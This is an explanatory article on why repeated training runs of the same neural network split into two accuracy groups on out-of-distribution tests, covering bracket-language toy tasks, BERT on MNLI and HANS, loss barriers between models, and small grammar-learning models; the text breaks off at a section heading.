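# Bimodal out-of-distribution accuracy across training seeds, and whether unstable runs should be excluded

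## What is bimodal accuracy across seeds?

Bimodal accuracy across seeds means that when the same neural network is trained many times, with only the random elements of training changed, the copies' test scores cluster around two separate values, with few in between. The pattern matters most when all the copies score alike on data like their training data and split into two groups only on other kinds of data. This suggests that the copies learned different solutions to the same task, and that an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

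### What the seed controls

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. A run is one complete training process, from the starting weights to the final ones.

The randomness in this process comes from a random number generator, which computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The starting number, called the random seed, determines the whole sequence. When Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a small language model further on a new task in *Below the Noise Floor*, the seed controlled the software's random number generators, the initial weights of the newly added parts, and the order of the examples on each pass through the data. Using the same seed on the same hardware gave bit-for-bit identical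 results.

What the seed controls depends on where training starts. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models from scratch, and the seed sets all the initial weights and the order of the data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, so their runs differed only in the order of examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added on top.

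A seed's numerical value is arbitrary, so seeds 7 and 8 are no more alike than seeds 7 and 5,000. Training is also very sensitive to small differences. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit in the starting weights made runs disagree as much as changing the seed, and found that the result depends on the length of training.

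### Why the training data can leave the rule open

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a network answers correctly. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on new examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on examples from a source that differs from the training data in a known way. McCoy and colleagues point out that standard language test sets come from the same process as the training sets, so we can't tell from a high score whether a network has learned something deep about language or only a shortcut.

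Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to label strings of brackets True or False. The networks could use either of two rules. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule labels a string True if o(n) = c(n), meaning that it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match.

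| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | training set and ID test |
| `(()(` | False | False | training set and ID test |
| `())(` | True | False | diagnostic set |
| `)()(` | True | False | diagnostic set |

If the training set contains only strings like the first two, on which the rules agree, it is an ambiguous training set, meaning that both rules fit it equally well. The ID test doesn't distinguish the rules either, since a network that counts and a network that checks nesting both score 100%.

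A diagnostic set consists of OOD examples on which the candidate rules give different answers. Here, those are strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that are not properly nested. If nesting is the intended rule, the correct answer is always False, so a network that checks nesting scores 100%, while one that only counts brackets answers True every time and scores 0%. The scores would be swapped if the experimenters had intended counting. A network that always answers False would also score 100% under the nesting rule, but it would get only half of a balanced ID test right, so the ID score is needed to rule it out.

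The general term for this situation is underspecification, which comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on ID data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no way to choose among them. If the procedure responds only to ID performance, arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which model it returns.

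This differs from the case in which the wrong rule fits the training data. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the label. Retraining that classifier should produce the same fault. When the training set is ambiguous, a fault may appear in some runs but not others. D'Amour and colleagues look for this variation among models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. They evaluate the models on specially designed inputs, which they call a "stress test". A diagnostic set is a stress test built to distinguish between particular rules.

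### One peak or two

Accuracy nearly always varies a little between seeds, and the scores usually cluster around one value. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) was about 0.15 percentage points. Even that small spread was mostly luck with particular test images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the images did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

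This is because the errors were close to independent. Knowing that a run got one image wrong was almost no help in predicting whether it would get another wrong. The total of thousands of nearly independent hits and misses tends towards a bell-shaped distribution, with most scores near the mean and fewer further out.

On a diagnostic set, a network's errors can be strongly correlated. A network that counts brackets instead of learning nesting, for example, gets every string wrong. If 80% of runs learn nesting and score 100%, and 20% learn counting and score 0%, the mean is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80%, although no run scores close to 80%. The runs that learn nesting are 20 points above the mean and the others are 80 points below it, so the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 20² + 0.2 × 80²) = √1600 = 40 points.

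In a second imaginary population, each run has an 80% chance of getting each of 1,000 strings right, independently of the others. The mean is again 80%, and about 80% of runs again get any given string right. But the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and nearly every run scores between 76% and 84%. The mean describes a typical run quite well here, but it describes no run in the first population, where the usual summary, "80 ± 40", gives a range that extends to an impossible 120%.

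Small samples can hide the second peak. With an 80/20 split, three runs all land in the larger group about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and a researcher who stopped there would report 100% accuracy with no variation. Safety research also needs more than one run per model to establish that a result is consistent across seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines whether models start misbehaving on unrelated questions after training on insecure code, and reports that only 2 of 12 open-source models did so consistently across seeds.

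When scores have two peaks, the most common score can also change much more than the mean. If the share of runs scoring 100% rose from 45% to 55% and the rest stayed at 0%, the mean would rise by ten points, while the most common score would jump from 0% to 100%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) therefore treats such results as a mixture of successful and failing runs, and examines separately how often runs succeed and how well the successful ones perform.

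Accuracy can vary widely across seeds without being bimodal. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six seeds, which could affect only the order of the data and dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. Error rates spanned 0.04 points on new recordings from the familiar source and 8.57 points on a different collection of speech. The OOD spread is large, but six scores are too few to show whether the distribution has one broad peak or two narrow ones. Jordan also found larger real differences between runs on images unlike the training images, but did not report that the runs formed groups.

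### Unstable runs, failed runs and steady runs off the expected rules

In the 80/20 example, every run is committed, meaning it applies one rule to nearly all OOD examples. Actual experiments also produce runs that don't, and researchers have used words like "unstable" to mean quite different things.

An unstable run here is one whose ID accuracy stays steady while its OOD accuracy keeps swinging during training. Detecting one requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) measures the swings by total variation (TV), the average absolute change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a TV of 60 points. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a TV of only 0.67 points when measured over 150 steps between checkpoints.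 The alternating run's final score is not very informative, since stopping one checkpoint earlier would have turned 80% into 20%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, use "stability" differently, to mean the standard deviation of final performance across runs. Ten steady runs, eight at 100% and two at 0%, are highly unstable in this sense even though no individual run fluctuates. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the spread between runs with different seeds "seed noise" and the movement between checkpoints of one run "total variation". Its version of total variation subtracts a term for improvement.

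A failed run does not learn the training task itself. Mosbach and colleagues count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than always guessing the most common answer, which would score 50% on a balanced set of bracket strings. Low ID accuracy is enough to identify such a run, without a diagnostic set.

Failed runs can also produce two peaks in accuracy. In one training recipe that Sumit and colleagues tested, two seeds averaged about 85% on an ordinary held-out test and a third scored 0.9% because the network stopped generating text before giving an answer. That low score doesn't show that the network learned a second rule for the task. Two peaks are therefore weak evidence of two rules until someone has checked that the runs in both peaks learned the task.

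Some runs do well on ID data and are steady on OOD data but follow neither of the expected rules. One group of bracket networks judged OOD strings by their first symbol alone, answering True for an opening bracket and False for a closing one. This is a heuristic, meaning a shortcut that works on much of the training data but is not the intended rule. It gives the right answer on diagnostic strings that begin with a closing bracket, since these can never be properly nested, and the wrong answer on the rest. Exactly 55% of all badly nested strings with ten brackets of each kind begin with a closing bracket, and the runs in this group scored about 55%, which could be mistaken for random guessing.

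A run can be steady without having learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues, for example, describe runs that had memorised particular sentence patterns. These runs applied the intended rule to OOD sentences whose structure matched or resembled those patterns, but on sentences with very different structures they scored about 25%, which is chance on that task.

### The dispute over exclusion

The question of excluding runs comes from the same work by Qin and colleagues, which studied small language models whose training sentences fit two grammar rules. They note that theoretical work often treats variation between runs as noise with a single bell-shaped distribution, and report that their models' OOD accuracy was "clearly bimodal only when we exclude unstable training runs".

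There is a reasonable case for excluding unstable runs if the aim is to learn which solutions training can settle on. A run whose accuracy is still fluctuating has not settled on one, and its final score depends partly on when training stopped. Enough such scores will fill the gap between the two peaks in the accuracy distribution and hide a real division among the other runs.

But unstable runs are also outcomes of training. If 40 of 100 runs settle at 100% accuracy, 10 settle at 0% and 50 keep fluctuating, excluding the 50 leaves an 80/20 split, as in the example above. In that case, 80% of the stable runs learned the intended rule, but it would be badly misleading to say that training teaches the intended rule 80% of the time, because only 40 of the 100 runs settled on it and half never settled at all.

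The exclusion criterion also affects whether the remaining runs look bimodal. A filter on total variation removes runs whose accuracy swings but keeps a run that stays at 55%, so a third peak can remain. A filter that removes every run whose final score is far from both 0% and 100% would remove that peak, leaving only scores near the two ends.

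## Do text classifiers settle on different heuristics?

Text classifiers that differ only in their random seed can rely on a shortcut to very different degrees, even after training on an ordinary dataset not designed to be ambiguous. Evidence also suggests that BERT models fall into two groups that use different heuristics. This is less certain because most of the variation in their OOD scores lies within the larger group, and a similar model with longer pretraining showed no clear groups.

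### One hundred BERTs on one task

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. Each run made three passes through the training examples.

On new MNLI examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, so none of them failed. They also tended to agree on individual examples, with two runs giving the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 test examples, 6,526 were labeled correctly by every run and 526 by none.

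The diagnostic set was HANS, which tests for three heuristics. The most important here is the lexical overlap heuristic, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. A model that uses it wrongly concludes that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the two sentences contain the same words. The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that are unbroken strings of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic covers only those that are complete grammatical units of the premise, such as clauses. Given "If the artist slept, the actor ran", a model that uses the constituent heuristic wrongly concludes that the artist slept.

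On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50%, because HANS has only two answers, entailment and non-entailment. On another kind of lexical overlap, where the premise contains a misleading prepositional phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. On a third kind, passive sentences, nearly all runs failed, and the best scored 4%.

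The 17-point standard deviation is far too large to come from independent errors. HANS has 1,000 examples of each kind, so if each run had an independent 19% chance of getting each one right, the standard deviation would be √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1000), or about 1.2 points. But 17 points is also much smaller than the standard deviation would be if 19% of runs scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, which is √(0.19 × 0.81), or about 39 points. The best run got only two thirds of the swaps right, so no run had fully learned that swapping subject and object changes the meaning.

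MNLI contains some examples on which the lexical overlap heuristic fails, so it is not strictly an ambiguous training set either. In the premise of one MNLI test example, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. All 100 runs got it wrong. Examples like this give a small ID advantage to a model that uses word order, which matters later when we ask whether the groups differ only on OOD data.

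McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct labels, has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach. A local minimum is a set of weights from which every small change raises the loss. If so, small differences in the order of the data could determine which minimum a run ends up in. They inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not examine the loss at weights between those of the trained models.

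They also suspected that runs would vary more if researchers repeated BERT's pretraining with new seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports results from several such pretraining runs on a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. The average scores for each pretraining seed had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 when the researchers shuffled the runs as though the pretraining seed made no difference. So the pretraining seed mattered there, although the test measured social bias, not syntax.

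### Swings during training

The 100 BERTs were all scored at the end of training. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) also tracked accuracy during training, for BERT and several other models, each trained ten times with different seeds. BERT's accuracy on MNLI followed a smooth curve, while its accuracy on HANS and on a set of numerical reasoning problems kept fluctuating. On the numerical problems, two neighbouring checkpoints of the same run could have very different scores.

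At the end of training, the highest and lowest HANS scores were only about four points apart, compared with the 66-point range above, because Zhou and colleagues reported accuracy on HANS as a whole. The heuristics give the right answer on half of its examples, and nearly every run does well on those. The examples on which lexical overlap fails make up a sixth of the set, so a 24-point difference on them changes overall accuracy by only four points.

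To find out where the variation comes from, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let C(i) be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of examples. Then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C(i)) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(C(i), C(j)),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The first part is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlated errors add. For BERT on MNLI, the independent part is a little over half of the total variance. On HANS it is less than 1%.

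HANS has such strong correlations because its sentences were generated from templates. A run that handles one sentence from a template correctly usually handles the others correctly too, so a thousand examples from the same template provide little more information than one. A small change in a model can therefore cause a large change in its score, both between seeds and between checkpoints. It is risky to treat a jump on HANS as evidence that a model has switched to a different general rule, because the model may have changed its answer to only one or two kinds of sentence.

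Zhou and colleagues tested whether runs with different seeds would look alike if each were stopped at a good moment. They chose each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy on 80% of the HANS examples, then measured accuracy on the other 20%. Compared with choosing checkpoints by MNLI accuracy, this raised the mean from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.57 to 1.51 points. So an unlucky stopping point does not explain most of the difference between seeds. Zhou and colleagues did not separate steady runs from unstable ones, so we can't tell whether the unstable runs were the ones with intermediate scores.

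### Measuring the barrier between two models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the loss between models directly, using the same 100 BERTs. Their method starts with linear interpolation, which mixes the weights of two trained models. If A and B are the two lists of weights, the mixture is

αA + (1 − α)B,

where α goes from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two models' values for it. They measured the loss of the mixture at steps of 0.1, on 512 examples from the ordinary MNLI test.

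Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise along this straight line. Juneja and colleagues began with the five BERTs that did best on the lexical overlap examples and the five that did worst. Models within each group were connected to one another, but between a model from the best five and one from the worst five, the loss tended to rise in the middle. This differs from earlier research on image classifiers, which had found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were connected.

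The barrier height (BH) measures this rise. With L for the loss, it is

BH(A, B) = max over α of { L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)] }.

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate between the two models. If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the mixture halfway between them has the highest loss, 0.8, the barrier height is 0.3.

This formula can miss a barrier that lies between two dips. Suppose the loss starts at 0.50, falls to 0.30, rises to 0.45, falls to 0.30 again and ends at 0.50. It never goes above 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, although the two low points have a ridge between them. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap (CG), which is the largest barrier height on any section of the line:

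CG(A, B) = max over P and Q of BH(P, Q),

where P and Q are any two points on the line between A and B. In the example, the largest value comes from placing P and Q at the two dips, which gives 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

They define a basin as a region where the loss of any weighted average of its models is at most a small tolerance, ε, above the same weighted average of their losses. Two models in a basin therefore can't have a convexity gap greater than ε, but small gaps between pairs of models don't guarantee that the models share a basin. When Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through three models from the same group, they still found a small barrier in the middle.

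### Two groups on MNLI

The next step was to calculate the convexity gap for every pair of models and group the models by spectral clustering. This method represents the models as a network, in which a small gap between two models is a strong link, and divides the network where few strong links are cut. It also gives each model a position, which shows how close the model is to the centre of its group.

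The smaller group contained 12 of the 100 models and averaged 9.6% on the lexical overlap examples, compared with 30.1% for the larger group. Juneja and colleagues call the larger group syntax-aware. They describe the smaller one as using a bag of words, meaning that its models respond to which words occur but not to their order.

The "syntax-aware" models had not necessarily learned the intended rule. An average of 30% is well below chance, and the larger group did worse than the smaller one on examples designed to defeat the constituent heuristic. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the larger group recognises clauses and wrongly assumes that the premise entails them, while the smaller group doesn't recognise clauses at all. On that reading, the two groups differ in which heuristic they use.

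"Bag of words" is at best an approximate description of what those 12 models do. In the constituent examples, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model that relied purely on word overlap would always answer "entailment" and score zero on them. That heuristic therefore can't explain why the smaller group does better there.

### Paraphrases and grammaticality

Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on two more tasks. They fine-tuned 100 BERTs to recognise duplicate questions using QQP, a set of about 400,000 question pairs from Quora. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs made by rearranging words, such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?". They also fine-tuned 48 BERTs on CoLA to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. CoLA's ID test uses sentences from the same linguistics publications as the training set, and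 its OOD test uses sentences from other publications.

| Test | Score | Larger group: mean (standard deviation) | Smaller group: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS lexical overlap (OOD) | accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP (ID) | F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP (OOD) | F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
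| CoLA (ID) | correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA (OOD) | correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

F1 combines the share of reported duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds. The CoLA score is a correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The QQP models also formed two groups, but the groups differ by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP. Even if this difference is reliable, it is weak evidence that one group had learned to use word order and the other had not. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the groups.

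On CoLA, 47 of the 48 models were connected, and the remaining one had the best OOD score. It was 2.6 standard deviations above the mean of the others, but the best of 48 scores from a bell-shaped distribution would typically be more than two standard deviations above the mean. It is more suggestive that the disconnected model was also the best one, since this would happen only once in 48 times if connectivity and OOD score were unrelated, but this is still a single model. Juneja and colleagues say that whether a second group turns up in such a small set is probably a matter of luck.

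They also used the QQP models to test whether the smaller, weaker group simply needed more training. They grouped the models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the boundary of the weaker group sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. They concluded that basins trap some runs, and that it may be possible to predict early in training which heuristic a run will end up with.

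This result comes from standard fine-tuning for three passes through the data, and longer training may change it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used a setup like McCoy's and notes that training beyond ten passes at the same learning rate significantly improved HANS performance in all of its settings. A run in the worse group after three passes may therefore leave it with more training, though an average improvement could also come entirely from runs already in the better group.

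### How separate are the groups?

Juneja and colleagues describe the distribution of lexical overlap scores as having a heavy tail, meaning more very low scores than one would expect, which is different from having two clear peaks. The smaller group accounts for part of this tail. Its best model scored about 16%, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean, so the two groups probably overlap. Based on the means and standard deviations in the table, group membership explains only about 30% of the variance in these scores, and almost all the rest is variation within the larger group.

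How strongly a model belongs to its group also predicts its behaviour. Models in the larger group that are near the boundary behave a little more like the smaller group than the rest of the larger group does. This pattern could come from two overlapping tendencies, but not from two fully separate rules. Spectral clustering can't show whether the division is real, because it will split any collection of models into two groups when set to produce two. That requires a separate statistical test.

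Juneja and colleagues argue that group membership is more closely related to OOD behaviour than to accuracy on the task itself. All 12 models in the smaller MNLI group were at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean on the lexical overlap examples, compared with at least 1.0 on MNLI itself. They also point out that models that did well on the constituent examples tended to do worse on MNLI, which would be unexpected if some models were simply better all round.

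The first of these arguments is weak. If we compare the groups' means instead, the ID test separates them better on MNLI, by 2.5 standard deviations compared with 1.9 on HANS. The contrast is much larger for QQP, with 7.0 standard deviations on the ID test and 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. Some of this could be an artefact, because the researchers measured ID performance and the convexity gaps on the same validation set. Even so, the groups differ on ID data as well as on OOD data. The ID difference on MNLI is only half a percentage point, which most researchers would ignore, while the difference on HANS is 20 points.

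The barriers also apply only to straight lines. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two MNLI groups along which the ID loss stayed nearly constant, so the basins are not completely separate. The groups depend on the training method too. When the researchers trained the added classifier with BERT's weights frozen before training the whole network, the gaps became much smaller and the clear groups disappeared.

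### Could the barriers be an effect of how the neurons are ordered?

A barrier can appear even between two networks that compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not its outputs. Averaging the original with the rearranged copy mixes unrelated neurons, so the loss may rise. To rule this out, researchers try to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before they interpolate.

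Juneja and colleagues tried this with an existing alignment method, but the best match it found left every neuron in its original place, so the barriers remained. This makes sense because all the runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so their neurons were unlikely to swap roles. The researchers note that a better reordering may exist, and *BUMP* (2026) recounts that the original demonstration of this method succeeded only on very wide networks with a particular kind of normalisation.

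Later methods have connected more models. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) aligned separately pretrained BERTs and lowered the barriers between them by allowing attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words to one another, to be matched in a different order. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also allowed other changes to the weights that leave a network's answers unchanged, and found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models. Those models did not share pretrained weights, so much of the barrier between them may have come from how their neurons were arranged. That explanation is less likely for McCoy's BERTs, which did share pretrained weights.

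If one of these methods connected the two groups of BERTs, the 20-point difference on HANS would remain, because alignment doesn't change a model's predictions. But the barrier would no longer be a good way to tell the groups apart.

### Where the models differ

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for where in the network the difference arises. They took the ten best and ten worst of McCoy's models on the lexical overlap examples and stitched them together in pairs, using the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of another. If both models represent sentences the same way at the join, the combined model should still work.

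Joining two models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI, whichever group they came from. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a good model to a bad one significantly reduced accuracy, while joining two models from the same group still had little effect. In a statistical comparison of the layers' outputs, the groups also diverged in the later layers. So the runs appear to process sentences in much the same way at first and to differ mainly in how they use the result.

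This supports the idea that the best and worst models work differently, and detecting the difference took only ID data. But Brown and colleagues chose the two extremes and left out the 80 models in between, so their comparison can show a difference between the ends of the range but not whether there is a gap in the middle.

Evidence also suggests that a single BERT does not contain two separate, competing solutions. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned a BERT on MNLI and then removed about half of its components, repeating this with 12 random seeds. The reduced networks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one kind of HANS example ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Their strengths also differed, with one network getting 41.4% of subject-object swaps right but only 18.0% of sentences with a misleading "if" clause, while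 another got 19.5% and 50.2%.

All of these reduced networks shared nine attention heads. Four of the nine attended to words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, as the lexical overlap heuristic requires. Removing just three of the nine lowered accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the heuristic, then handles the exceptions by adding heads that depend on it.

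If McCoy's BERTs developed in the same way, many of the intermediate scores could come from runs that had learned only some of the exceptions when training ended, with each score depending on how many the run had learned. This fits the wide spread within the larger group better than a choice between two finished rules does. It doesn't explain the barriers, which Bhaskar and colleagues did not measure.

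### How early do runs diverge?

Barriers can result from tiny differences near the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, so the change was the only difference between them. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks.

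The sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when made just 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes had any effect. Reordering the neurons did not reduce the barriers, which suggests the two copies had learned to do somewhat different things.

Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually much more stable, but more pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers. They also found that longer pretraining could reduce stability in OLMo, a larger language model, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

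This helps explain how data order could send two BERTs into different basins, and it fits the finding that models near the centre of a group tend to stay there. However, Kwok and colleagues did not test OOD behaviour, and their image classifiers reliably produced barriers with no sign that the trained networks fell into two groups. A barrier between two runs is therefore not enough to show that they use different heuristics. Juneja and colleagues' argument also depends on the finding that runs on the same side of a barrier behave alike.

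### Do newer models show the same split?

BERT is still sensitive to the seed in recent experiments. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinary BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI averaged 9.5% on the HANS lexical overlap examples where the heuristic fails, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, while their MNLI accuracy varied by only 0.2 points. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised the average to 54.3%, but its three seeds still varied widely, scoring 51%, 75% and 37%.

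The evidence for separate groups is weaker in other models. Juneja and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. It did much better on the lexical overlap examples. The barriers were about as high as BERT's, but the models did not form clear groups. Zhou and colleagues had found that RoBERTa's HANS scores varied much more between seeds than its MNLI scores did. So longer pretraining seems to have removed the groups, or at least made them hard to see, without removing the variation.

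More capable models score too high on HANS for it to reveal much of a split. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 98.5% accuracy on the lexical overlap examples for DeBERTa-v3-base, a later relative of BERT, and 99.0% for T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion weights. Runs of the same models might still split into two groups on a harder diagnostic set.

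Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, fine-tuned larger language models, with up to 30 billion weights, on very small training sets. When they trained on 16 MNLI examples and picked each run's best checkpoint by its HANS score, most runs of the three largest models did at least as well on the HANS lexical overlap examples as on MNLI. The final checkpoint usually did poorly. Each of the ten runs used a different set of training examples, so the differences between runs can't be attributed to the seed alone. In some runs, accuracy on HANS fluctuated heavily during fine-tuning, and in a few it changed dramatically after about 75 steps. The researchers described these models as changing their generalisation strategy partway through training.

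## What happens in grammar learning when unstable runs are removed?

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (the published version of *Sometimes I am a Tree*), report that removing the unstable runs from one set of small language models leaves two clear groups. The remaining runs apply a single grammar rule throughout, so they score close to 0% or close to 100% on the diagnostic set. The scores in between come from runs whose accuracy kept swinging. This result depends on varied training sentences, because models trained on only a few sentence structures could be stable and still score in the middle.

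These models are a cleaner test than the BERT models because they start from random weights and every training example of the task itself fits both rules.

### Two rules for forming a question

In the main task, question formation, the model reads a statement and turns it into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, so it depends on how the words group into clauses. The second task is tense inflection, in which the model puts a past-tense sentence into the present. Qin and colleagues give these examples:

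| Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | training set and ID test |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | diagnostic set |
| My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | training set and ID test |
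| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. | diagnostic set |

The question data go back to *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018), which tested an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Children all learn the hierarchical rule, though they rarely if ever hear the questions that would rule out the linear one, so Chomsky argued that they must have an innate constraint. McCoy, Frank and Linzen asked whether neural networks without such a constraint could learn the hierarchical rule from similarly ambiguous evidence.

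They tested six designs of recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, on two small artificial versions of English. They trained 100 networks from different initial weights for each combination of design and language, or 1,200 in all.

None of the training questions came from sentences whose subject has a relative clause, such as "who doesn't sing", because the two rules give different results for those sentences. A network trained without such sentences might learn that subjects can't have relative clauses, so the researchers added a second task, copying a statement unchanged, and included these sentences there.

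Even the best design got only about 13% of the diagnostic questions completely right. Many errors, such as repeating or omitting a word, have nothing to do with the choice of rule, so the researchers scored only the first word of each question, which is the auxiliary that the network moved. They used sentences with two different auxiliaries so that the first word would identify which one had moved. In the version of English with "do" and "does", they also required both auxiliaries to agree with the subject, so that the network couldn't choose the right one from agreement alone.

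This scoring affects how we should interpret a middling result. A model that picks randomly among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" gets 25%, while one that picks randomly between the two auxiliaries in the sentence gets 50%. A model could also get 50% by applying the hierarchical rule to half the sentence types and the linear rule to the rest.

Accuracy often varied considerably among the 100 networks of a single design. Most LSTMs with attention scored low, for example, but one was almost perfect. The researchers concluded that it is important to examine many initialisations before saying what an architecture tends to learn.

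In a follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), scores for one design also varied widely, from 17% to 90%, when only the seed changed. The paper gives the median for each design and puts the individual results on a website. A second group of runs may not show up in a median at all. If 70 runs scored 0% and 30 scored 100%, the median would be 0%.

The 2020 paper also introduced the tense task. The past tense "smiled" is right for one zebra or several, but in the present tense the model has to choose between "smiles" and "smile". The linear rule matches the verb to the most recent noun, and the hierarchical rule matches it to the subject. In the training sentences, both nouns are singular or both are plural, so both rules give the same verb form. The score is the share of diagnostic sentences in which the model gets the main verb right.

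All the ordinary recurrent networks that learned this task overwhelmingly followed the most recent noun. Some had designs that tended to follow the hierarchical rule for questions, so the rule a design tends to follow on one task is a poor guide to the rule it will follow on the other.

### A late switch between rules

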